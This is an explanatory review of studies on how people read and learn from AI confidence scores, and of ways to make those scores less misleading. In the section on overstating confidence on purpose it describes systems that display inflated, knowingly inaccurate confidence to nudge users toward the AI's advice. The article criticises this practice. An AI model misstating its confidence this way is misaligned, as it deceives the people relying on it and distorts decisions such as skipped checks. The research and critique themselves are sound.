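In the one direct comparison involving AI, people trusted a percentage slightly less than a label. None of these studies measured whether percentages lead to more wrong decisions than words do. To find out, researchers could ask each participant what percentage "likely" means to them, then show either the word or that percentage beside AI answers the researchers know to be right or wrong, and count how often participants follow the wrong ones.

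## What people learn from repeated use

In most of these experiments, people used an unfamiliar AI for less than an hour. Someone who works with the same system every day might discover that it is right only 60% of the time when it reports 83% confidence, and the misleading score would do harm only until then. People can learn this quickly if they find out after every case whether the AI was right, but they seem to learn very little without that information.

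### Fifty trials with immediate feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn how well an AI's confidence scores indicate whether it is right. On each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. They then saw the AI's answer about which colour was the most common, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They had to say whether the AI was right, and found out immediately. Every colour had the same number of dots, so participants could judge the answer only by its score.

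The AI was right half the time. Each participant used one of four versions:

| Version | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Correct judgements, first 10 → last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% → 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% → 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% → 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% → 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. In those last ten trials, they also accepted 92% of its right answers. A typical participant finished the whole experiment in about nine minutes.

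The reversed version, in which high confidence was a sign of error, was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted users as failing to learn if they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. By that definition, 44% failed in the reversed version, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the others.

The overconfident version was easier to learn than most real overconfident systems would be. The way the researchers generated its scores implies that answers marked 80% were right about 95% of the time, and those marked 60% only about 1% of the time. Participants could do very well by accepting every answer above a cut-off of around 75%. If a system's "80%" answers were instead right 65% of the time and its "60%" answers 50% of the time, no cut-off would separate right answers from wrong ones, and each outcome would be much weaker evidence about what the scores mean. The experiment's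 scores had an AUROC above 0.99, which real scores seldom come near.

### How a newcomer reads 83%

To describe the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model to the participants' judgements. It assumes that a person who sees a stated confidence $c$ converts it into a perceived accuracy $v$, the chance they give the AI of being right. The relationship is a straight line in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong):

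$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's baseline trust in the AI and $w$ is their sensitivity to its score. Someone with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ accepts every score as stated. Someone with $w = 0$ ignores the scores, and someone with a negative $w$ trusts the AI less when its score is higher.

At the start, the estimated averages were 0.60 for baseline trust and 0.69 for sensitivity. The log-odds of 83% are 1.59, so a newcomer's reading of it is 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.59 = 1.69 in log-odds, or about 84%. The table compares some other readings with those of a person who has spent 50 trials with the overconfident AI, by which time the averages were about −1.9 and 2.8:

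| Stated confidence | Newcomer's reading | Reading after 50 trials | Overconfident AI's actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% | under 1% |
| 60% | 71% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 23% |
| 83% | 84% | 93% | 99% |
| 95% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |

On average, newcomers took a confidence score of 83% almost at face value. They overestimated the AI mainly at low scores, treating an answer marked 50% as if it had about a two-in-three chance of being right. If this holds elsewhere, people new to confidence scores may err more by discounting low scores than by trusting high ones too much.

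These readings are group averages inferred from the model. No participant reported what they took 83% to mean, and none saw that exact figure because of the rounding. The readings also varied widely between people. Someone whose starting sensitivity was one standard deviation below average would read 83% as 24%, while someone one standard deviation above average would read it as 99%.

The model changes both terms after each trial, in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. With $g = 1$ if the AI was right and $g = 0$ if it was wrong:

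$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v) \qquad\qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of the steps, and they differ depending on whether the AI was right. Suppose a newcomer takes a confidence score of 83% to mean an 84% chance of being right, then sees the overconfident AI get an answer wrong at 90% confidence. At the average learning rates for that AI's group, the newcomer's estimate for a score of 83% falls to 76%. If the answer had been right, the estimate would have risen to 87%. A confident mistake has more effect than a confident success, mostly because it is more surprising.

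The model also suggests that the people who failed with the reversed scores had partly adjusted to them. Like everyone else, they began with a positive sensitivity, but they ended with an average of 0.01, compared with −2.15 for those who learned. They had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but hadn't begun to treat it as a bad one.

### When the outcome is late, partial or missing

In this experiment, a participant saw about 25 errors in 50 trials and learned of each one immediately. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes two or three errors in 50 cases, and its users may see only some of the outcomes. For example, a doctor who accepts "benign, 83%" usually orders no biopsy, so they mostly learn the outcomes of cases where they doubted the software.

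Even users who find out whether every answer was right need time to notice an inaccurate score. If answers marked 83% are right only 60% of the time, a user will typically see about six right answers in the first ten. But even if the score were accurate, about one set of ten in 14 would have six or fewer right answers. If one output in twenty has that score, the user needs about 200 cases to see ten.

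Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what people learn with and without feedback. They displayed no confidence scores, so their results concern an AI's track record. In one of their experiments, students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer chosen by the researchers. On the first four questions it argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. On the fifth it argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of, and persuaded this share of students to give it up:

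| | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Student saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Student did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback learned to resist an AI that had misled them, but they also became easier to mislead if it had been right before. Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. Trusting a source with a good record is reasonable, but an AI that has given four correct answers can still get the fifth wrong.

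In another experiment without feedback, students rated the AI that was always wrong as less accurate than the one that was always right, but on the last question they followed both about 90% of the time. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often delayed, as with financial or dietary advice, or hard to interpret, as when a job application could have failed for many reasons, and some questions never get a definite answer.

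Feedback doesn't always change people's stated opinion of an AI either. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 tasks with an AI. After learning each outcome, participants estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67% of the 7,200 reports, the estimate was the same as before. Participants who never changed their estimate started and ended about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy. The others also started about 30 points away but ended 21 points away.

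Rounding may explain some of this stubbornness. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten past cases. By Bayes' rule, one success should raise the figure to only 73%, and a person who thinks in steps of five or ten points might well leave the slider alone. Biswas and colleagues also caution that an unchanged report doesn't prove an unchanged belief. When reports did change, the average change was about the same as in the researchers' Bayesian benchmark.

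People may also struggle to apply what they have seen when comparing two sources. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, had 60 people watch two fictitious human advisers make 120 decisions, and revealed the truth each time. Participants then placed 60 bets on cases where the advisers disagreed. They did not correct for each adviser's tendency to overstate or understate confidence in the way the researchers had predicted. But the evidence had some effect, since a more confident adviser had more influence only if their confidence was also well calibrated. A user choosing between two AI systems, like the trivia teams choosing between 93% and 87%, has a similar problem.

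Frequent feedback may not make a poor confidence score harmless. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers gave people feedback after each of 192 image-recognition trials. They found that displaying a weak classifier's confidence cut the odds of a correct final decision by 23%. That figure covers the whole session, so the harm could have shrunk as people gained experience.

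### After a run of confident mistakes

Experience can also make people too cautious. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game with 60 questions about invented facts, so nobody could know the answers. Players saw the AI's answer and confidence score, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the outcome. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with scores of 45–85% on its right answers and 20–55% on its wrong ones. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and had scores of 70–100%.

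The group that saw a run of confident mistakes bet 5 cents on average and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw no such run. Another group saw five right answers with very low scores in the same positions. Their bets fell less, but they later earned only 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after the confident mistakes and 5.2 in the group that saw neither.

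When the confident mistakes were all in one subject, either mathematics or trivia, players afterwards bet less on questions in both subjects, though the drop was larger in the subject with the mistakes.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident mistakes:

| Confident mistakes | Later earnings | Average bet, last 20 questions | Correct judgements, last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
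| 0 | 207¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 118¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

By the end, players who had seen five confident mistakes judged the AI almost as accurately as those who had seen none, but they still bet less. A single confident mistake had no statistically clear effect on bets.

Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust in the AI, but it comes closer to measuring how sure players were of their own judgement. Someone convinced that the AI was wrong could bet the full 10 cents on that. Some loss of confidence was also reasonable, because every answer with a score above 55% had been right until question 11, and then five in a row were wrong.

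Users of a well-calibrated system will see confident mistakes too, since about one in six of its "83%" answers is wrong. If they take these mistakes as proof that the scores are worthless, they will start to reject good advice. The game doesn't show how often this happens, because its mistakes came in a block and its scores really had stopped being accurate.

### Users' own confidence moves towards the AI's

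Repeated exposure to an AI's confidence scores may also change how confident people are in their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore had 270 people do the income-prediction task from Zhang and colleagues' study. Several of the researchers had also worked on the city-photo study. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, rating their confidence in each. In the middle stage, the AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence scores also averaged 80%. Participants in that stage gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's, so any influence on these first answers came from earlier questions.

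The researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's average of 80%. The gap narrowed while people worked with the AI, and was still narrower after it had gone. The table gives the change from the first stage in standard deviations:

| | With the AI | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| No feedback on answers | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Feedback after each answer | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

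The change was small to moderate, and it continued after the AI was gone mainly among people who never found out whether they were right. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched.

For most participants, this movement was in the wrong direction. They were right about 64% of the time and already overconfident, but less confident than the AI. If someone with 64% accuracy goes from 72% to 76% confident, their overconfidence grows from 8 points to 12. The AI's 80% confidence matched its own accuracy, so even a well-calibrated score could make users' confidence in themselves less accurate. This could reduce reliance on the AI, because people who overrate their own answers have less reason to accept the AI's. In the study, participants with worse-calibrated confidence did reject more of the AI's correct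 advice, but this correlation doesn't show that the change in their confidence caused the rejections.

The experiment also can't establish that the AI's scores caused the drift. No group did all 120 predictions without an AI, and no group saw an AI with a different average confidence. Most people started below 80%, so anything that made them more confident, including practice, would have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, but note that some people who began above 80% came down, which suggests that the AI did more than raise everyone's confidence. However, people with unusually high first scores tend to come down on a second measurement anyway.

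*When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (2025), NUS Computing's own account of the experiment, overstates the findings. It says confident people became less sure of themselves when the AI "displayed hesitation", but the experiment never compared a hesitant AI with a confident one.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment that did include people who received no advice. Participants planned four events, and some had advice from a generative AI on the second and third. Between the first event and the fourth, confidence in their own planning fell by about the same amount in both groups. This doesn't rule out the drift found in Singapore, because the analysis measured the overall change in confidence, and some people's confidence could have risen towards the AI's level while others' fell towards it.

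## Ways to make the number less misleading

People don't reliably learn from experience to correct for a bad confidence score, so making scores less misleading is mostly up to the developers who produce them and the organisations that use them. They can change the number itself or what surrounds it. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies on people, and a remedy that makes a score more accurate doesn't always change what people do with it.

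### Correcting the score before anyone sees it

The most direct remedy is to calibrate the score before displaying it. Temperature scaling does this with a single number. Isotonic regression uses past cases with known outcomes to fit a curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. The curve can take any shape that never goes down, so it can correct a system that is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others, but it is more likely than temperature scaling to fit chance patterns in the past cases.

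Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, applied isotonic regression to two neural networks, one that predicted rain in Australia and one that predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. The expected calibration error fell from 8.9 points to 0.8 for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans, with almost no change in accuracy.

They then tested how people responded. In the rain task, 150 online workers each saw 20 forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 175 others rated how likely they were to approve each loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. Everyone learned each outcome and rated their trust in the model. Calibration made no clear difference to trust or to how closely people's decisions followed the predictions.

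Participants had little chance of noticing the improvement. Even if every forecast said 80% and was accurate, the share of rainy days in a set of 20 would typically differ from 80% by about nine points, which is as large as the error that calibration removed. Accurate scores can still improve decisions without anyone noticing, but the study didn't measure how good the decisions were. The city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues did, and accurate scores improved people's accuracy by about five points more than scores that were ten points too high or too low.

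### Adjusting for how people weigh probabilities

Nizri and colleagues also tested a second correction, based on prospect theory. This is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, and it holds that they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The usual weighting function is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

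With $\gamma = 0.71$, an estimate for Americans from an international survey, people treat a chance of 83% as if it were about 71%. The correction runs the function backwards. It displays a higher figure, chosen so that the weight people give it equals the calibrated probability. The inverse has no simple formula, so the researchers used an approximation. Working out both gives these figures:

| Calibrated probability | Approximation used in the study | Exact inverse |
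|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 56% | 56% |
| 70% | 85% | 82% |
| 83% | 96% | 93% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 97% |
| 95% | 100.7% | 99% |

The approximation overshoots at high probabilities. A screen would have to show 100% for an event that fails to happen one time in twenty.

When the researchers added this adjustment to the calibrated scores, people's decisions in both tasks followed the predictions significantly more closely than with calibration alone. People's trust in the model didn't change significantly.

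The stronger link between predictions and decisions may partly reflect how the study measured it. The study used a correlation, and the adjustment spreads the displayed figures out towards 0% and 100%. If people responded to each figure exactly as before, with the same random variation in their ratings, spreading the figures out by 30% would raise a correlation of 0.71 to 0.79. One group saw similar figures with random outcomes, and their decisions followed the predictions less closely. That suggests people pay less attention to forecasts that don't come true, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the wider spread. Following a prediction more closely also doesn't in itself make a decision better, and the study doesn't report whether the adjusted figures led people to approve more of the loans that borrowers repaid.

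The adjustment also assumes that people discount an 83% score. In the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, people new to an AI took 83% to mean about 84% on average. Prospect theory describes how much weight people give to probabilities when they choose between gambles, which may differ from what they believe the probabilities are. Showing 96% instead of 83% would misinform someone who takes scores at face value.

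### Overstating confidence on purpose

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) recorded how 246 people changed their answers after receiving advice on four tasks: dating paintings, identifying cities from photographs, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. People changed their answers only about half the time. The researchers trained neural networks to predict these reactions, then searched for the displayed confidence that would give the simulated users the best final answers.

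Their formula works on log-odds. If $A$ is the log-odds of the advice being right according to its original confidence, with $A > 0$, the displayed confidence is

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha A + \beta)}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the displayed confidence rise faster, and $\beta$ sets its minimum. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, 55% becomes 77%, 83% becomes 93%, and no displayed score is below 73%. The scores stay in the same order, so their discrimination doesn't change.

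The researchers tested the fitted formula on new participants, 50 per task, who saw either the original or the inflated confidence. Among Americans, inflation improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. British participants did only two of the tasks, and inflation raised their accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement across both countries was significant (p = 0.009).

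The advice in these experiments didn't come from an AI. The researchers averaged the answers of earlier participants, which produced an adviser much better than most individuals:

| Task | People alone | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 64% | 90% |
| Cities | 71% | 88% |
| Sarcasm | 73% | 78% |
| Incomes | 70% | 78% |

This probably explains much of the conflict with Li and colleagues' city-photo experiment, in which inflated scores led to worse results than accurate ones. The AI in that experiment was only slightly more accurate than people alone, so people had little to gain from following it more often. With the paintings, almost anything that made people follow the advice would have helped. Participants in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues also got no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't easily discover that the confidence was inflated.

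### When a score stops being a report

One defense of these adjustments is that a score is useful only through its effect on the person who reads it. If people treat a true 83% as 71%, displaying 93% gives them a more accurate impression than displaying 83% would. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the change as a possible "nudge", but they acknowledge that the AI in their experiments can mislead users and say the method isn't yet suitable for practical use.

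The adjusted figure is no longer accurate, and it misleads people who take it literally. Suppose a wrong output costs an insurer £100 and checking one costs £10. If the output has an 83% chance of being right, leaving it unchecked costs £17 on average, so a claims handler should check it. A handler who sees an adjusted figure of 96% will calculate an average cost of £4 and skip the check, which loses the insurer an average of £7 per case.

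People also pass scores on. A doctor may copy one into a patient's record, and the investigator in Robert Dillon's case put the 93% figure into a warrant application. Another program may use the score in a calculation, and software doesn't have the bias the adjustment was meant to offset. Adjusted probabilities can also add up to more than 100%. The approximation used by Nizri and colleagues turns an 83% chance of rain into 96% and the 17% chance of a dry day into 10%, for a total of 106%.

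One adjustment also doesn't suit everyone, because newcomers in the dot experiment seem to have read the same score very differently. Users' interpretations change with experience too. If they learn from feedback that outputs marked 96% are right 83% of the time, the adjustment stops working, and the developer has to inflate the scores again to get the same effect. To an auditor comparing scores with outcomes, this would look like ordinary overconfidence.

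A developer could show the true figure and separately recommend following the AI's advice. For example, the screen could show 83% and add, if true, that people who followed the AI in similar cases did better than those who relied on their own judgement. This encourages people to use the advice without misstating how likely it is to be right. Neither study tested this alternative, so it isn't clear that distorting the number is necessary.

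### Rounding the number and explaining it

Rounding 83% to "about 85%" is easy and loses little information when the score is based on few past cases. The main problem arises near a cut-off. If a hospital accepts outputs scored 85% or higher, an output scored 83% would pass only because of the rounding, so software should apply the cut-off before rounding the score.

Rounding the score may have only a small benefit. Zhang and Schwarz found that precision had no influence when people thought a number came from an automated procedure. Rounding also doesn't improve calibration. If outputs marked 83% are right only 60% of the time, labeling them "about 85%" is just as misleading.

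Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, an example in its guidance for designers, recommends matching the precision of an interface's language to the system's performance. It suggests phrases such as "I am 60% confident that…" and "I'm not sure, but it seems…". It draws on the medical-question experiment by Kim and colleagues, which tested hedges but no percentages. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users. The hedges in the experiment, for example, were placed at random and would probably have done harm if the AI had been more accurate.

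A screen can also state what the number measures and what evidence it is based on. For the mole classifier, it might read "83 of 100 past answers with this score were right, at this hospital, in 2025". For face recognition, it might read "similarity 93 out of 100, not the chance that this is the same person". Such labels address the misreadings that Warren and colleagues found in their interviews. But someone has to collect the past cases, keep them up to date and fit the explanation on the screen.

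People seem to respond to a model's track record. Nizri and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated overall accuracy and the accuracy people saw for themselves affected trust more than the confidence score on each prediction.

The track record has to come from the system that made the prediction, though. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, told 27 students that an AI had historically been right about 76% of the time on visual puzzles. This was a rough average of two systems: a specialised network that had been right 87.9% of the time, and the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had solved 10 of 16 puzzles, or 62.5%. Each prediction came from only one of them, so the stated figure was about 12 points too low for the network and 13 too high for Claude. With only 16 puzzles, Claude's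 figure also has a margin of error of about plus or minus 24 points.

### The best support differs by task

In two further experiments, Cohen and colleagues compared percentages with other kinds of help. They chose ten difficult questions for each experiment so that the AI would be right on six. In the first, 100 students solved visual puzzles. Those without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups that saw the AI's answer, with or without extra help, got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw the AI's probability for every option scored highest, but the differences among the four weren't significant.

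In the second experiment, 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5:

| What students saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
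| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations were clearly the best support here, and the only support that raised people's accuracy above the AI's 60%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem, whereas people solving a visual puzzle have to translate the words back into shapes.

The percentages may matter more than the type of task. On the law questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so they were a poor guide to its mistakes. The probabilities were more spread out on the puzzles. A more informative score might have helped with the law questions too. The two experiments also used different models and explanations, so they can't show which difference mattered. The models are well out of date, and each group had only 20 students.

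### Handing over the uncertain cases

A system can withhold scores below a cut-off or replace them with a message such as "needs review". Hiding only the score is risky because the answer still influences people, as it did in the diabetes experiment by Chen and colleagues. If the system also withholds the answer, the person has to decide the case without it.

Passing uncertain cases to a person improves accuracy only if the person gets more of them right than the system would. For example, a system might get 76 of 80 cases right when it marks them 95%, and 7 of 20 when it marks them 35%, for a total of 83 out of 100. If a person takes the 20 uncertain cases and gets 12 right, the total rises to 88. If these cases are hard for people too and the person gets only 5 right, it falls to 81.

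Cohen and colleagues calculated how a cut-off would have changed the results for students who saw probabilities with the visual puzzles. Their rule accepted the AI's answer automatically when its top option was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. When the AI was right, the final answer would have matched it 95% of the time, up from 76%. However, students would have corrected 31% of the AI's mistakes, down from 38%.

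This result was calculated afterwards from 20 students' answers to ten puzzles, and none of the students used the rule while solving them. A cut-off that works on one set of cases may fail on another, as Brom and Weigang found across languages and regions. Automatic acceptance also means that nobody checks wrong answers that have high confidence scores.

### Asking for the user's judgement first

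Someone who answers before seeing the AI's output has to form an independent opinion, and any disagreement with the AI is a sign that the case needs another look. The organisation also gets a record of how often people abandon correct judgements. However, this adds a decision to every case, and people may become attached to their first answer.

The study of 27 students by Cohen and colleagues suggests that this attachment can be strong. The students attempted each puzzle alone, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, they switched to the AI's 82% of the time if their confidence was 1, but only 36% if it was 5. Their confidence was a poor guide, since they rated it 3.7 on average but got only 37% of the puzzles right. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 50%. An explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate.

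The study had no group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so it can't show whether answering first helped or hurt. In most experiments on confidence scores, people give a first answer only so that researchers can measure how they change their minds. A hospital that wanted a record of first judgements with less extra work could ask for them on a random sample of cases.

### Showing how past scores turned out

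A system could show that only 31 of the last 50 outputs it scored between 80% and 90% were right. Pooling results from everyone who uses the system in the same setting would give each person this evidence much faster than their own cases would.

The record can mislead if it leaves out the cases nobody checked. Suppose the software labels 100 moles "benign, 83%" and 17 of them are malignant. Doctors doubt 20 of the results and order biopsies, which find that 10 of those moles are malignant. A record based only on the biopsies would suggest that the software was right half the time, though it was right about 83 of the 100 moles. A fair record also needs follow-up on the results that doctors accepted, which takes time and money.

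Even an accurate record may not be enough, since feedback and a warning together barely improved people's accuracy in the city-photo experiment.

### What AI companies ask of their models

Chatbot developers can set rules for how a model talks about its confidence. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to express uncertainty in everyday language, such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer asks for them. Models should use round numbers or ranges for uncertain quantities. In one example about extinct large animals, "over 100 species" and "100-150 species" are acceptable answers, but "127" is not.

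OpenAI revised the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rule on percentages, but they omit some smaller edits from both revisions. In March 2026 OpenAI described the Spec as a target, not a claim that its models already follow it perfectly.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to be calibrated and open about how confident they are. It doesn't set a general preference for words or numbers.

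OpenAI's preference for words over numbers avoids false precision when the model may have little basis for a figure. But a reader can take "likely" to mean a quite different probability from the one the model uses it for. A user who needs to compare risks can ask for a percentage, but will get a better estimate only if the model's percentages are well calibrated.

The Model Spec also ranks outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. If the five outcomes were worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, a model would get the best average score by answering plainly when it had more than a 50% chance of being right and not answering when it had less, so it would never need to hedge. If a confident wrong answer were worth −4 points instead, hedging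 would be best between 50% and about 83%. This fits OpenAI's advice to express uncertainty more explicitly when a mistake could do serious harm.

### Legal and police rules

Laws and workplace policies can limit what people do with a score, however they interpret it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the article generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this verification rule.

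These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 doesn't prescribe a format for confidence scores. It emphasizes awareness, which may achieve little on its own, as the city-photo experiment suggests.

Police policies that treat a face match only as a lead, such as Kentucky's model policy, go further by requiring other evidence whatever the score. An officer who misreads a similarity score as a probability then does less harm, although gathering the evidence takes time and some investigations will stall. But the policy has to be enforced. The Jacksonville Beach police already had a written rule of this kind when their investigator sought a warrant for Dillon. The policy also has to specify what counts as other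 evidence. A line-up built around the software's candidate adds very little, whereas a fingerprint or a record of where the person was at the time of the crime could show that the match is wrong.
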